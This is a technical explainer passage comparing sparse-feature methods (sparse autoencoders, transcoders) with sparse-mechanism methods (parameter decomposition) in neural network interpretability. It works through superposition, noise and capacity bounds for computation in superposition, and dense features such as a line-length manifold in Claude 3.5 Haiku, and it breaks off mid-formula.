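# Sparse mechanisms or sparse features: what a decomposition of a neural network should make sparse

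## Features, mechanisms and two kinds of sparsity

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A network of any useful size contains too many numbers to study one at a time, so researchers start by dividing it into parts that a person can examine separately. They disagree about which parts to look for. Most methods divide up the signals that pass through the network, while a newer family of methods divides up the stored numbers used to compute those signals. Both aim for sparsity, which means that only a few parts matter on any given input, but they make different things sparse, and for some networks the results have little in common.

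### Weights, activations and rank

A neural network turns one list of numbers (which might encode an image or a stretch of text) into another, in a series of layers. The simplest kind of layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a fixed offset called the bias, and then applies a nonlinearity to each number in the result. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Without the nonlinearity, any number of layers would reduce to a single matrix and bias. Each position in the list that the nonlinearity produces is called a neuron.

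The entries of the matrices are the network's weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one input, so it changes with the input.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary. A rank-one matrix is the product of a column vector u and a row vector v, and its output is u scaled by how far the input points along v. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways, so choosing one of these sums requires a further reason to prefer it.

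### Storing more features than dimensions

Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many don't, so neurons are a less obvious choice of parts to study than they first seem. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Researchers therefore tend to work with features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations. If several features are present at once, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of which properties count as features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions without committing to any.

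Directions need not line up with neurons, and there can be more of them than the layer has dimensions. Storing features this way is called superposition, and Elhage and colleagues built the standard demonstration of it. Their introductory example is a network that takes in five features, squeezes them into two numbers and tries to recover all five. With x for the list of five features and W for a matrix of two rows and five columns, it computes

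h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction in the plane that stores feature i. Wᵀ is the transpose of W, so the network reads each feature along the same direction that stores it. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with errors on more important features weighted more heavily. In the artificial training data, each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

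When all five features are present on every input, the trained network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90% it stores all five, and the arrows form a pentagon.

An idealised pentagon shows why this needs sparse features. Its five arrows have length one and are 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is on, at full strength, reading back along the arrows gives 1 for feature 1, about 0.31 for each neighbour and −0.81 for each of the two arrows on the far side. The four unwanted readings are interference. ReLU removes the negative pair, and a bias of −0.31 cancels the positive pair. This leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for everything else, which is the right answer at reduced strength (slightly longer arrows would fix that). If features 1 and 3 are both on at full strength, their arrows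 add up to a short arrow that points exactly along feature 2. After the bias and the ReLU, the network outputs 0.31 for feature 2, which is absent, and zero for the two features that are present.

So the pentagon handles one feature at a time well but gets some combinations completely wrong. This tradeoff is worthwhile only if those combinations are rare. Two or more of the five features occur together on about 8% of inputs at 90% sparsity, and on about 26% at 80% sparsity. The nonlinearity matters just as much. Elhage and colleagues found that a version of the network without the ReLU stores only as many features as it has dimensions, however sparse the data.

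A space of n dimensions can fit only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A wide layer can therefore represent very many features with little interference between any two.

All of this concerns storage, since the five-feature network only stores its inputs and reads them back. Elhage and colleagues went on to train networks that compute absolute values in superposition, but *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) points out that the storage model doesn't show how a network could compute with features while they stay compressed. Computing with features also takes far more room than storing them, because of the extra noise that *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) analyses.

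### Looking for sparse features

If a layer holds features in superposition, each of its activations should be a sum of a few directions from a much longer list. A sparse dictionary is an attempt to recover that list. The version that Bricken and colleagues used, the sparse autoencoder, is a small extra network trained on the activations of the first one. Its entries, called latents, each have a direction dᵢ. For an activation x, an encoder computes a strength fᵢ for every latent (a weighted sum followed by a ReLU, so that many strengths come out as exactly zero), and the autoencoder rebuilds the activation as

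x′ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to reduce, on average over a large set of activations,

L = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active latents, and λ sets how much extra error is acceptable in exchange for using fewer of them. Researchers want to limit the number of non-zero strengths, written L0, but this count changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient for training, so the penalty uses the sum of the strengths instead. The directions all have length one, since otherwise training could make the penalty arbitrarily small by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths to match.

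Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons, training dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on about 8 billion activations. They note that the objective does not depend on how the network later uses the activation. They consider this an advantage because a latent's downstream effects can then serve as an independent check on it.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, changed only the target. Their transcoder takes in the input x of an MLP (the part of a language model's layer that consists of a matrix, a nonlinearity and a second matrix) and tries to predict the MLP's output:

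L = ‖MLP(x) − x′‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The autoencoder describes an activation, while the transcoder imitates the step from one activation to the next. The transcoder's latents were no harder to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 latents of each kind from a model with 410 million parameters, without knowing which method had produced which, and judged 41 of the transcoder's interpretable against 38 of the autoencoder's. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 latents each and still train on a reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. Cross-layer transcoders, a variant, read the input of one MLP and help predict the outputs of all the later ones.

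A transcoder describes its own computation, in which the network's weights do not appear. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argue that this makes it hard to relate the transcoder's account to the weights and nonlinearities that perform the network's computation, and so hard to edit the weights precisely or predict what the network will do on unfamiliar data. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a January 2025 essay from Apollo Research, raises a related worry that studying activations in isolation may find "features of the activations", which capture statistical patterns in the data, rather than the features that the model's own computations use. Bricken and colleagues had taken no position on whether networks are really made of features, though they found similar features in different models and counted that as some evidence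 that they are.

### Looking for sparse mechanisms

Also in January 2025 at Apollo Research, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed decomposing the weights instead. All the weights of a network, written one after another, form a single, very long vector. This vector is a sum of mechanisms, which are vectors that each carry out one distinct piece of the network's computation. A weight of 0.7 might be the sum of 0.5 from one mechanism and 0.2 from another, and a single mechanism can involve many neurons in several layers. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The mechanism for this fact may be spread across the network and still be one vector. Removing that vector should change the output on inputs where the network uses the fact and leave it the same everywhere else.

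Bushnaq and colleagues describe two ways a network can leave most of its weights unused on a given input. A piece of a weight matrix that responds only to one direction contributes nothing when the activation has no component in that direction. When a neuron's input is negative, ReLU sets its output to zero, so the weights leading out of that neuron also contribute nothing.

In the five-feature network, the matrix W is the sum of five rank-one matrices, each of which keeps one column of W and has zeros elsewhere. If only feature 3 is present, replacing W with the third matrix hardly changes the output, because this mostly removes interference that the bias and the ReLU would have removed anyway. These five matrices are good candidates for the network's mechanisms. Singular value decomposition, the textbook way of splitting a matrix, would give at most two pieces because W has rank two.

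There are now two criteria for a good decomposition:

- **Sparse features:** on each input, few latents are active.
- **Sparse mechanisms:** on each input, the network needs few parts of its weights.

We can tell whether a latent is active by reading its strength from the encoder, but whether the network needs a mechanism depends on what the output would have been without it. In an interview with Filan (2025), *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Sharkey, who co-wrote the Apollo proposal, compared this second test to taking the brakes off a car. When the driver isn't braking, removing the brakes makes no difference to how the car moves, so they are not part of the explanation at that moment.

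### Four combinations

The criteria agree in the five-feature network because each feature has one mechanism, and the two are active on the same inputs. They may not agree in other networks, since a network can have any combination of sparse or dense features and sparse or dense mechanisms, where "dense" means that most of them are active on most inputs.

| | Sparse mechanisms | Dense mechanisms |
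|---|---|---|
| **Sparse features** | The five-feature network: few features are present, and each uses only its own column of W | A layer that applies the same rotation to every input, where each input is a sum of a few features |
| **Dense features** | Many small circuits in one network, few of them running at once, with every number inside a running circuit non-zero | A network whose neurons are above zero on every input, so that each layer acts as one fixed matrix, with data in which every feature is always present |

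Sharkey suggested the rotation, which would be inserted between the two halves of the toy network. The stored features would be as sparse as before, but every input would need the whole rotation. Braun and colleagues make the same point with a layer that applies a fixed linear map to language data. A transcoder could describe that layer with an ever longer list of ever more specific latents (known as feature splitting), even though the weights contain a single map that is always in use. Both examples are thought experiments. Sharkey could not recall a finished test of the rotation case and wanted to see one.

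In the lower left cell, "dense" applies only inside a running circuit. Bushnaq and Mendel describe circuits that each occupy a small subspace of the activations and are idle on most inputs, so activity across the whole layer is still sparse. Inside a running circuit, the representation can take any form and need not consist of separate directions of which only a few are active. *Rotations in Superposition*, a post from December 2025, gives an example of a network with hand-coded weights that performs many conditional rotations, each on a two-dimensional feature. A point moving around a circle almost never has a zero coordinate, so sparse directions describe it poorly, while "this rotation is on" is a short and accurate description. Because the weights were set by hand, the example shows that such networks can exist, but not whether training produces them.

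The lower right cell is a problem for both criteria. Sharkey guessed that networks trained on modular addition (sums that wrap around, as on a clock face) may belong there, with every mechanism running all the time. A search for sparse mechanisms would then return the original network, an outcome Sharkey was willing to accept. Smaller parts of language models may behave the same way. In the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a commenter mentions parts of the decomposed model that are used on nearly every token, and concedes that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if all of them ran at every position of every text.

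The difficulty isn't limited to any particular method. If two parts of a network always work together, no input distinguishes them, and a criterion that counts what each input needs gives no reason to separate them. Filan gave the example of a steering wheel and a speedometer, which both operate whenever the car is on the road. Sharkey agreed that distinguishing such parts requires inputs on which they don't work together, so a decomposition always depends on the range of inputs used to produce it.

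Declaring the whole network a single mechanism also scores well on the second criterion, because every input then needs exactly one mechanism. Braun and colleagues rule this out by requiring three properties together. Faithfulness means that the parts add up to the original weights. Minimality means that the network needs as few parts as possible on each input. Simplicity means that each part involves as little machinery as possible, for example matrices of low rank in few layers. The undivided network is not simple. Dividing the network into individual neurons is faithful and gives simple parts, but explaining any one output takes a great many of them. A transcoder has simple parts and uses few at a time, but it is not faithful because its weights are not the network's.

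Braun and colleagues built attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) around these requirements. Several of them, including Sharkey, have since moved to Goodfire, an interpretability company, where the work has continued with stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD, June 2025) and adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD, 2026). VPD is the first of the three methods to decompose a complete language model.

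## Why interference limits how many mechanisms can run at once

A layer can store far more features than it has dimensions, and to some extent a network can also run more mechanisms than it has neurons. Researchers have designed several networks that compute more functions than they have neurons, using features stored in superposition. This is called computation in superposition. Storage capacity grows exponentially with width, but the number of independent circuits that fit in a network grows only roughly with the square of its width, and only if few of them run on the same input. The requirement that few circuits run at once is the main theoretical reason to expect sparse mechanisms.

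### Logic gates in superposition

The theory began with logic gates, in the January 2024 post *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) expanded part of it into formal proofs in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. They consider m features that are each either present (1) or absent (0), and a layer that has to compute the AND of every pair. A single neuron can compute one AND, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. The obvious design therefore uses one neuron per pair, or about m²/2 neurons.

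Their own design can use far fewer neurons if only a few features are present at a time. It connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1, so the neuron fires only if at least two features in its subset are present. To check whether features 4 and 9 are both present, you average the neurons whose subsets contain both. If both are present, all of these neurons fire. If not, a few may still fire because of other features, but averaging keeps their effect small. For a fixed number of present features, the number of neurons grows only as a power of log m, or roughly as √m if the features already arrive in superposition. These growth rates describe very large m and leave out large factors. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the power of the logarithm alone is about 25 billion for a million features.

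Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all the pairwise ANDs readable. They take this as a sign that real networks may well contain something like their design. They also caution that if even a random layer makes a function readable, being able to read that function off a trained network is weak evidence that the network uses it.

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how wide an activation must be for one further layer to read every pairwise AND from it, with a separate output unit for each pair. If k of the m features are present, the interference on a single reading is of order √(k/D), where D is the width. When m is vastly larger than k, the required width is between about 2k log m and 16k log m. The lower figure applies if all the answers must be right with high probability and the designer can tune the bias. The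 higher figure applies if the expected number of wrong answers must go to zero and the bias is fixed at a midpoint. In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with the width.

Each layer's outputs are slightly wrong, and when they become the next layer's inputs, the errors can grow at every step. Hänni and colleagues therefore follow each computing layer with a correction layer, which pushes the values back towards 0 and 1. With these correction layers, a network of width D can emulate a Boolean circuit about D^1.5 gates wide on almost all sparse inputs, but it needs twice as many layers.

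*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) uses a counting argument to bound how far any design could improve on this. Suppose one architecture must be able to compute any ordered list of m′ ANDs, depending only on how we set its weights. Different lists need different weights, and there are so many lists that specifying one takes on the order of m′ log m′ bits. A network with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight holds on the order of D² bits, so it can compute at most about D²/log D outputs, even if we allow some errors. Representing m′ outputs without computing them could take as few as log m′ neurons. Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to the D²/log D limit and makes no errors, for inputs with a small fixed number of present features.

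Shi and colleagues explain that this limit doesn't apply to the all-pairs layer of Hänni and colleagues, which computes about m²/2 outputs with roughly √m neurons. The layer always computes the same function, so its weights don't have to select one function from a very large family. The D^1.5 and D² figures don't measure quite the same thing either, although *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) connects the D² figure to a real difference in design: Adler and Shavit threshold their values after each stage, while Hänni and colleagues pass on approximate ones.

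### From gates to whole circuits

Few mechanisms in a real network are likely to be single AND gates. In *Circuits in Superposition* (October 2024), Bushnaq and Mendel replaced the gates with arbitrary small networks that share one larger network. Only a few of the small networks run on any input. They concluded that the number of small networks that fit is proportional to the number of weights in the large network, not the number of neurons.

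That conclusion still holds, but part of the argument for it was wrong. A commenter under the post agreed with the noise estimate for one layer but calculated that the noise would grow too quickly over the following layers. A sequel in June 2025 corrected the error analysis and changed how the circuits share neurons, and the construction below is the corrected version.

Take T embedded circuits, each a small network that is d neurons wide, and one large network that is D neurons wide. All of them have the same number of layers. If aₜ is the activation of circuit t in one layer and A is the activation of the large network in the same layer, then the next layer computes

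aₜ′ = ReLU(wₜaₜ) in the circuit, and A′ = ReLU(WA) in the large network

The circuits' weights wₜ are given, and the designer chooses W so that the large network imitates all the circuits. The circuits have Td neurons in total, more than the large network's D, so they have to share neurons.

Each circuit neuron gets S copies in the large network. Neurons from the same circuit never share a network neuron, because they tend to be active together. A neuron of one circuit may share at most one network neuron with the neurons of another circuit. The assignment changes from layer to layer, so that a circuit doesn't keep sharing neurons with the same circuits.

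The embedding matrix Eₜ has a row for each of the large network's D neurons and a column for each of circuit t's d neurons. An entry is 1 if the network neuron carries a copy of the circuit neuron and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the circuit's activation aₜ by Eₜ writes it into the large network. The unembedding matrix Uₜ = (1/S)Eₜᵀ reads it back by averaging over the S copies of each circuit neuron.

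If only circuit t has written anything, this reading is exact. If another circuit has written a vector v, then reading circuit t gives either zero, when the two share no neurons, or v/S, when they do. Two randomly chosen circuits share neurons with probability of about S²d/D. The mean square of the leak is therefore

(S²d/D) × (1/S²) = d/D

times the squared length of v. The number of copies cancels out, because extra copies make collisions more frequent but also weaker. They are still useful in the unlucky case where all z running circuits share neurons with the same circuit, since the leak is then at most about z/S.

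The large weight matrix is

W = Σₜ Eₜ′wₜUₜ

where Eₜ′ is the embedding matrix for the next layer. Each term reads one circuit's activation, applies that circuit's weights, and writes the result to the circuit's neurons in the next layer. The first layer is an exception, because the designer can place the inputs wherever they are convenient and so avoid errors there.

This sum has the form that parameter decomposition looks for. Each term is one circuit's contribution to the weights, with rank at most d, and the terms sum to exactly W. Bushnaq and Mendel tentatively suggested that real networks might share this property and that a suitable optimisation could then recover the individual circuits. A circuit's stages don't have to line up with the network's layers. If one stage is spread over several layers, a researcher who studies the activations of a single layer will find partial results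 that are hard to interpret.

### Idle circuits still have weights

The error calculation makes four assumptions:

- At most z of the T circuits run on any input.
- The activations of an idle circuit are all zero.
- An idle circuit tolerates some noise, meaning that a small disturbance in one layer doesn't switch on its neurons in the next.
- The weights of different circuits are uncorrelated.

We can trace the errors by following one input through the network, assuming each running circuit's activation has a size of about 1. In layer 1, the running circuits write to their neurons, some of which also belong to idle circuits. Reading an idle circuit should therefore give zero, but it gives a leak of typical size √(zd/D), because each of the z running circuits adds d/D to the leak's mean square. Running circuits also leak into one another, with a typical size of √((z − 1)d/D). These leaks are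 the embedding overlap error, the same kind of interference that arises when a layer only stores features.

Layer 2 adds something that storage does not have. An idle circuit's activations are zero, but its weights are still part of W, and they multiply whatever the network reads from that circuit's neurons. In layer 2 they multiply the leak. The result goes to the idle circuit's neurons in the next layer, some of which belong to running circuits, so a small part of the signal that leaked out of the running circuits comes back to them as noise. One idle circuit returns a mean square of about (d/D) × (zd/D). Nearly all of the T circuits are idle, so a running circuit receives a total of

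T × (d/D) × (zd/D) = zTd²/D²

This is the propagation error, the largest of the errors. It depends on the total number of circuits T because every circuit's weights are in the matrix on every input, whereas an absent feature adds nothing to a stored activation.

Noise in the running circuits accumulates, and each layer after the first adds about the same amount. At layer l, the typical error is of order

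√((l − 1)zTd²/D²)

A third error, the ReLU activation error, occurs when interference pushes a neuron's input across zero, turning the neuron on when it should be off, or the reverse. It doesn't change the estimate, because the figures for the other two errors are pessimistic enough to cover it.

The flat part of the ReLU stops idle circuits from passing noise on to one another. Otherwise the noise would grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer, which is greater than 1 whenever circuits have to share neurons. A neuron that belongs only to idle circuits should have an input at or below zero, and if the circuits tolerate a little noise, the leak isn't enough to lift that input above zero. The neuron's output is then exactly zero, so noise gets through only at neurons that some running circuit is using.

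Each circuit should therefore use only a small share of the network's neurons, since every neuron that lets the signal through also lets noise through. The June 2025 sequel tentatively extends this prediction to real networks. The prediction is compatible with about 20% of the MLP neurons in the language model GPT-2 being active on a typical input, because it limits how many neurons each circuit uses, not how many are active at once. A pair of neurons can also block noise while both are on. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is flat below 0, where both neurons are off, and above 1, where both are on.

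The calculation also affects how to design experiments. The propagation error first appears in layer 2, so a toy network with only one computing layer doesn't have this error. To study how training handles this noise, researchers need either a deeper network or a shallow one with noise added to its inputs.

### How many circuits fit

All the circuits together have Td² weights per layer, and the large network has D². So the squared error at layer 2 is z times the fraction of the network's weights that the circuits would fill if we stored them separately. Doubling either the number of circuits or the number that run at once doubles this error.

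This is the typical error. If every circuit has to work on every input, what matters is the worst case over a huge number of combinations of running circuits. Treating the noise as normally distributed, the worst-case error is of order √(z²T log T × d²/D²). For this to stay below the signal, the number of circuits can be at most of order

T ≈ D²/(z²d²)

up to logarithmic factors. If the network only had to store the circuits' activations, without computing anything from them, the limit would be of order (1/d)e^(D/8zd).

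As an example, the table compares the errors the formulas give at layer 2 for circuits of width 10, relative to a signal of 1, with all unknown constants set to 1.

| Network width D | Circuits T | Running at once z | Typical error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,500 | 1,000 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 5,500 | 1,000 | 30 | 0.31 | 4.5 |
| 55,000 | 100,000 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

In the first row, the leak into each idle circuit in layer 1 is about 0.07. Together, these leaks cause an error of 0.10 in each running circuit in layer 2. With 30 circuits running, the typical error of 0.31 might still be tolerable, but the worst-case error is several times the signal, so some circuits will fail on some inputs.

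The third row shows the quadratic growth. A network ten times as wide can hold a hundred times as many circuits at the same typical error, although the worst-case error rises a little because of the logarithm. Wide networks also gain more from sharing neurons between circuits, as the ratio of circuit neurons to network neurons rises from about 1.8 in the first row to about 18 in the third.

For the network in the first row, the storage formula allows the activations of about 900 million circuits. The computation formula allows about 34,000, before the logarithm reduces it further. Even the 1,000 circuits in the table, with their error of 0.10, have a total of only 100,000 weights per layer, in a network with 30 million. Because the constants are guesses, these figures show how the limits scale but aren't estimates for a real network.

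Bushnaq and Mendel give a general reason for the D²/d² part of this limit, which resembles Adler and Shavit's counting argument. The large network's weights have to specify what every circuit does, and they can't hold more information than they have bits. Although a network can have more features than its activations have dimensions, it can't have more independent operations than it has weights, which Bushnaq and Mendel express as "there is no superposition in parameter space". There is no such general argument for the dependence on z, which comes from the noise in this particular construction, so another construction might do better.

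These results are also about weights chosen by hand. Bushnaq and Mendel picked their layout because it is easy to prove things about, and they note that correlations between real circuits might favour a different one. They add that nobody knows whether real data is sparse in a way that would make such circuits worth learning. Shi and colleagues similarly note that none of these constructions comes with a guarantee that gradient training would find its weights.

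### A test with rotations

The formulas describe very wide networks, so a follow-up experiment in December 2025 tested the corrected construction on a network of modest size, the hand-coded network of conditional rotations described earlier. In every layer, each circuit rotates its two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle if an "on-indicator" α is 1.

They had first tried plain rotations, which don't tolerate noise in the required way. A rotation turns a small noise vector into another noise vector of the same size, so an idle rotation circuit would never block anything. With the indicator, each coordinate of the new vector is

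ReLU(rotated coordinate + 2α − 1) − α

If α is 1, the extra 1 keeps the ReLU's input from going negative, and subtracting it afterwards leaves the plain rotation. If α is 0, the input is −1 plus some noise, so the output is zero. The indicator α passes through a step function, ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5), which removes any error smaller than 0.25.

The assumption of uncorrelated weights was false for these circuits because they all handle the indicator in the same way. The researchers therefore split each circuit's weights into the average over all circuits and the circuit's own deviation from that average. They embedded the two parts differently so that interference from the average would not add up in one direction.

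The main test used a network of width 1,000 and 557 circuits of width 4, or a little over two circuit neurons for each network neuron. An error of 1 in the rotated vector is no better than guessing the average. The average circuit beat this baseline for the first four of five rotations when one circuit was running, and for the first three when more were running. All 557 circuits beat it for two rotations with one running, but for only one rotation with two running. With three running, at least one circuit failed to beat it on some input at the first rotation.

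Adapted to these circuits, the formula gives a much more favourable result, a mean squared error of only about 0.03 after five rotations when one circuit is running. It fails here because it assumes that noise never switches on a neuron that should be off. In the later layers, the noise became large enough to switch on such neurons. They let through more noise, which switched on still more neurons. The researchers call this a "seizure". Their predicted errors were mostly accurate while the actual errors were small, but increasingly too low as the actual errors grew.

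In the discussion under the post, one of them said the theory works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. For a network of width 1,000 with circuits of width 4, that allows 250 circuits, the same number that would fit without sharing any neurons. If the same threshold holds for a network of width 10,000, it allows 25,000 circuits, where 2,500 would fit without sharing. So the test supports the error formula where errors are small, but it doesn't yet show that a network can compute reliably over several layers when its circuits have many more neurons in total than the network does.

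*Ping pong computation in superposition*, a reply from the same month, avoids noise altogether in the special case where exactly one circuit runs. It divides each layer into blocks of neurons and assigns a pair of blocks to each circuit. The circuit's activation alternates between its two blocks, while a very large negative bias holds every other block at exactly zero. Because each pair has its own circuit, the number of circuits can still grow with the square of the number of blocks. The method does not carry over directly to several circuits at once. The motivation for avoiding noise in the intermediate layers is that neural networks can amplify small disturbances a great deal, so the constants hidden in formulas like the ones above may be large and are hard to determine.

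If each independent circuit takes up this much of a network's capacity, it is puzzling that language models can memorise so many facts. The researchers who ran the rotations test suspect that many of the facts are not independent. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is" both lead to "Paris", so a single lookup could serve both. Recall may also need fewer layers than five successive rotations, so errors would have fewer steps in which to build up. One of the researchers added that in very early attempts to decompose GPT-2 Small, the smallest model of its family, layers rarely seemed to have more rank-one pieces than neurons. If that holds up, the model has far fewer mechanisms than the theoretical limit allows.

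## How features can be dense while mechanisms are sparse

The noise calculation limits how many circuits can run at once, but it barely constrains how a circuit uses its own neurons. Bushnaq and Mendel pointed out in *Circuits in Superposition* that the representations inside a running circuit "don't have to be sparse or linear". A circuit of width 10 might use all ten of its neurons whenever it runs. It might also store a quantity as a point on a curve, as the hand-coded rotation circuits do, instead of as a distance along a fixed direction.

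In the earlier example, three of 1,000 circuits run at once, and each circuit has width 10, so there are 10,000 coordinates in total. All 30 coordinates of the running circuits can be non-zero, while the other 9,970 are zero. The representation is then dense inside each running circuit, but only 0.3% of all coordinates are non-zero. If all circuits run equally often, each coordinate is also non-zero on 0.3% of inputs.

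The claim is weaker than it first sounds, because the construction assumes that an idle circuit's activations are all zero. Sparse mechanisms therefore make the features sparse too, in groups of ten. Each input activates 3 circuits, or 30 coordinates, and both numbers are small next to 10,000. A sparse dictionary could in principle list every coordinate and use 30 of them per input.

However, optimizing for sparsity does little to favor those coordinates. If ten numbers are always non-zero together, a rotated set of ten axes may describe them just as well, and a longer list of more specific latents may do better.

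### Covering a curve with latents

A circle is the simplest case. Suppose a feature is an angle θ, stored as the point (cos θ, sin θ), and all angles are equally likely. Strengths can't be negative, so a dictionary that uses the two axes needs a pair of opposite latents for each. A longer dictionary can space n latents evenly around the circle and build each point from its two nearest neighbours. With ideal strengths, both descriptions are exact. The sparsity penalty from the autoencoder's objective, the sum of the strengths, then averages

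tan(π/n) / (π/n)

| Latents on the circle | Share of inputs on which each is active | Average sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 1.27 |
| 12 | 17% | 1.02 |
| 36 | 6% | 1.003 |

The penalty falls as the dictionary grows, although the feature is the same circle in every row. L0 doesn't change, because two latents are active at a time. But with 36 latents, the nearest one alone comes within 9% of the right point, so if that error is acceptable, the dictionary can use one latent instead of two.

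A real encoder computes each strength with a weighted sum and a ReLU, so it can't match these ideal values exactly. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) tested autoencoders on a circle and found that they still lowered their total loss slightly by covering the circle with more latents, each active less often. A manifold here is a curve or surface on which a feature's values lie. The paper raises the concern that a dictionary may cover manifolds with latents it could have used for rarer features.

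Language models do contain features like this. Engels and colleagues gave early evidence by finding circular representations of some concepts, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recount in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025). *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that in the open language model Llama 3.1 8B, autoencoders mostly tile a manifold with latents that each respond to one region and overlap with their neighbours, rather than capturing it with a compact set of latents.

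The most detailed example comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. To predict line breaks in text of a fixed width, a model must track how many characters the current line already contains. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) rewrapped prose to widths between 15 and 150 characters and recorded Haiku's residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. They averaged the recordings for each character count from 1 to 150. These averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions account for 95% of their variance.

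Gurnee and colleagues also had a dictionary of 10 million latents for this model. Ten of its latents cover the curve, with two or three active at a time. The curve rebuilt from those ten closely matches the original, apart from slight kinks near the latents.

Either description works, but the curve is much simpler to reason with. Gurnee and colleagues call the burden of breaking a model into many small latents and interactions a "complexity tax". Avoiding it takes researchers a lot of time, and is only straightforward when they already know which quantity to look for. They can train a dictionary without guessing the quantity first, and in this case the latents led the researchers to the curve.

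### Features that are never off

The character count is also dense in a stronger sense than the coordinates of an embedded circuit are. Every token (a word or piece of a word) is some number of characters into its line, so the count has a value on every input. Group sparsity doesn't cover a feature that is never off.

An always-present feature that shares directions with other features interferes with them on every input. In the pentagon network, the bad combinations of features were tolerable because they were rare. A bias can cancel the average interference from an always-present feature, but not the part that varies with the feature's value. In the circuit construction, a circuit that is always active takes up one of the z places on every input, and the error given by the formula grows with z.

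Alternatively, a network can give the feature its own subspace, nearly orthogonal to those of other features. Reserving six dimensions in a layer of width 5,500 uses about 0.1% of the width. A network can do this for quite a few dense features, but their combined dimensions can't exceed the layer's width, whereas sparse features can greatly outnumber the dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues similarly consider the character count's subspace less likely to be shared with many other features because it is densely active, and so more reasonable to remove as a unit in an experiment.

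Even if a feature is always present, the mechanisms that read it can be idle most of the time. Let p be a position between 0 and 1, and let α be 1 if the input calls for a task that uses the position and 0 otherwise. A single neuron can compute

ReLU(p + α − 1)

The neuron's output equals p when α is 1 and zero when α is 0. The weight that reads p receives a signal on every input, but the neuron passes it on only when the task is present. A network with one such neuron for each task would have a dense feature that many neurons read, with only a few of those neurons active on any one input.

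Haiku's line-breaking works partly this way. It uses attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate the curve for the character count to align it, at a small offset, with a similar curve for the line width. Such a head attends strongly to the previous line break when the count is slightly below the width, which signals that the line is nearly full. Together, several heads with different offsets give a finer estimate of the remaining space.

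When Gurnee and colleagues removed the count's subspace from one early layer, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. In a second experiment, they replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count, only within the six dimensions. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line. So Haiku represents the count all the time but seems to need it on only a small share of tokens.

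These experiments changed activations, not weights, so they don't directly show how many mechanisms read the count. Gurnee and colleagues traced the calculation of the count to heads in the first two layers, where five heads in the first layer already predict it well (R² = 0.93). These heads presumably have to compute the count throughout the line, including on the many tokens where it doesn't affect the next prediction. If a mechanism is active only when the output depends on it, these heads are inactive on most tokens. In the noise calculation, they are active throughout the line, because their signal is present and can leak into other circuits. A decomposition that tests which mechanisms the output depends on can therefore find fewer active mechanisms than the noise calculation would include.

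### Dense latents as artefacts

Many dictionary learning researchers first encountered dense features as a nuisance. Their autoencoders kept producing some latents that were active on more than 10% of tokens, occasionally as many as half, and that were often hard to interpret.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) looked at the densest latents in several dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small. The two densest were the same in every dictionary. One was stronger later in the text and active on about 40% of tokens, while the other was stronger earlier and active on about 35%. Some of the other dense latents came in pairs with nearly opposite directions, and the rarer member of each pair seemed uninterpretable. The paper conjectured that these pairs were an optimisation failure, in which one latent cancels out mistaken activations of the other.

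Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, explain why training doesn't discourage dense latents. If latent i is active on a fraction pᵢ of tokens, the average L0 is

Σᵢ pᵢ

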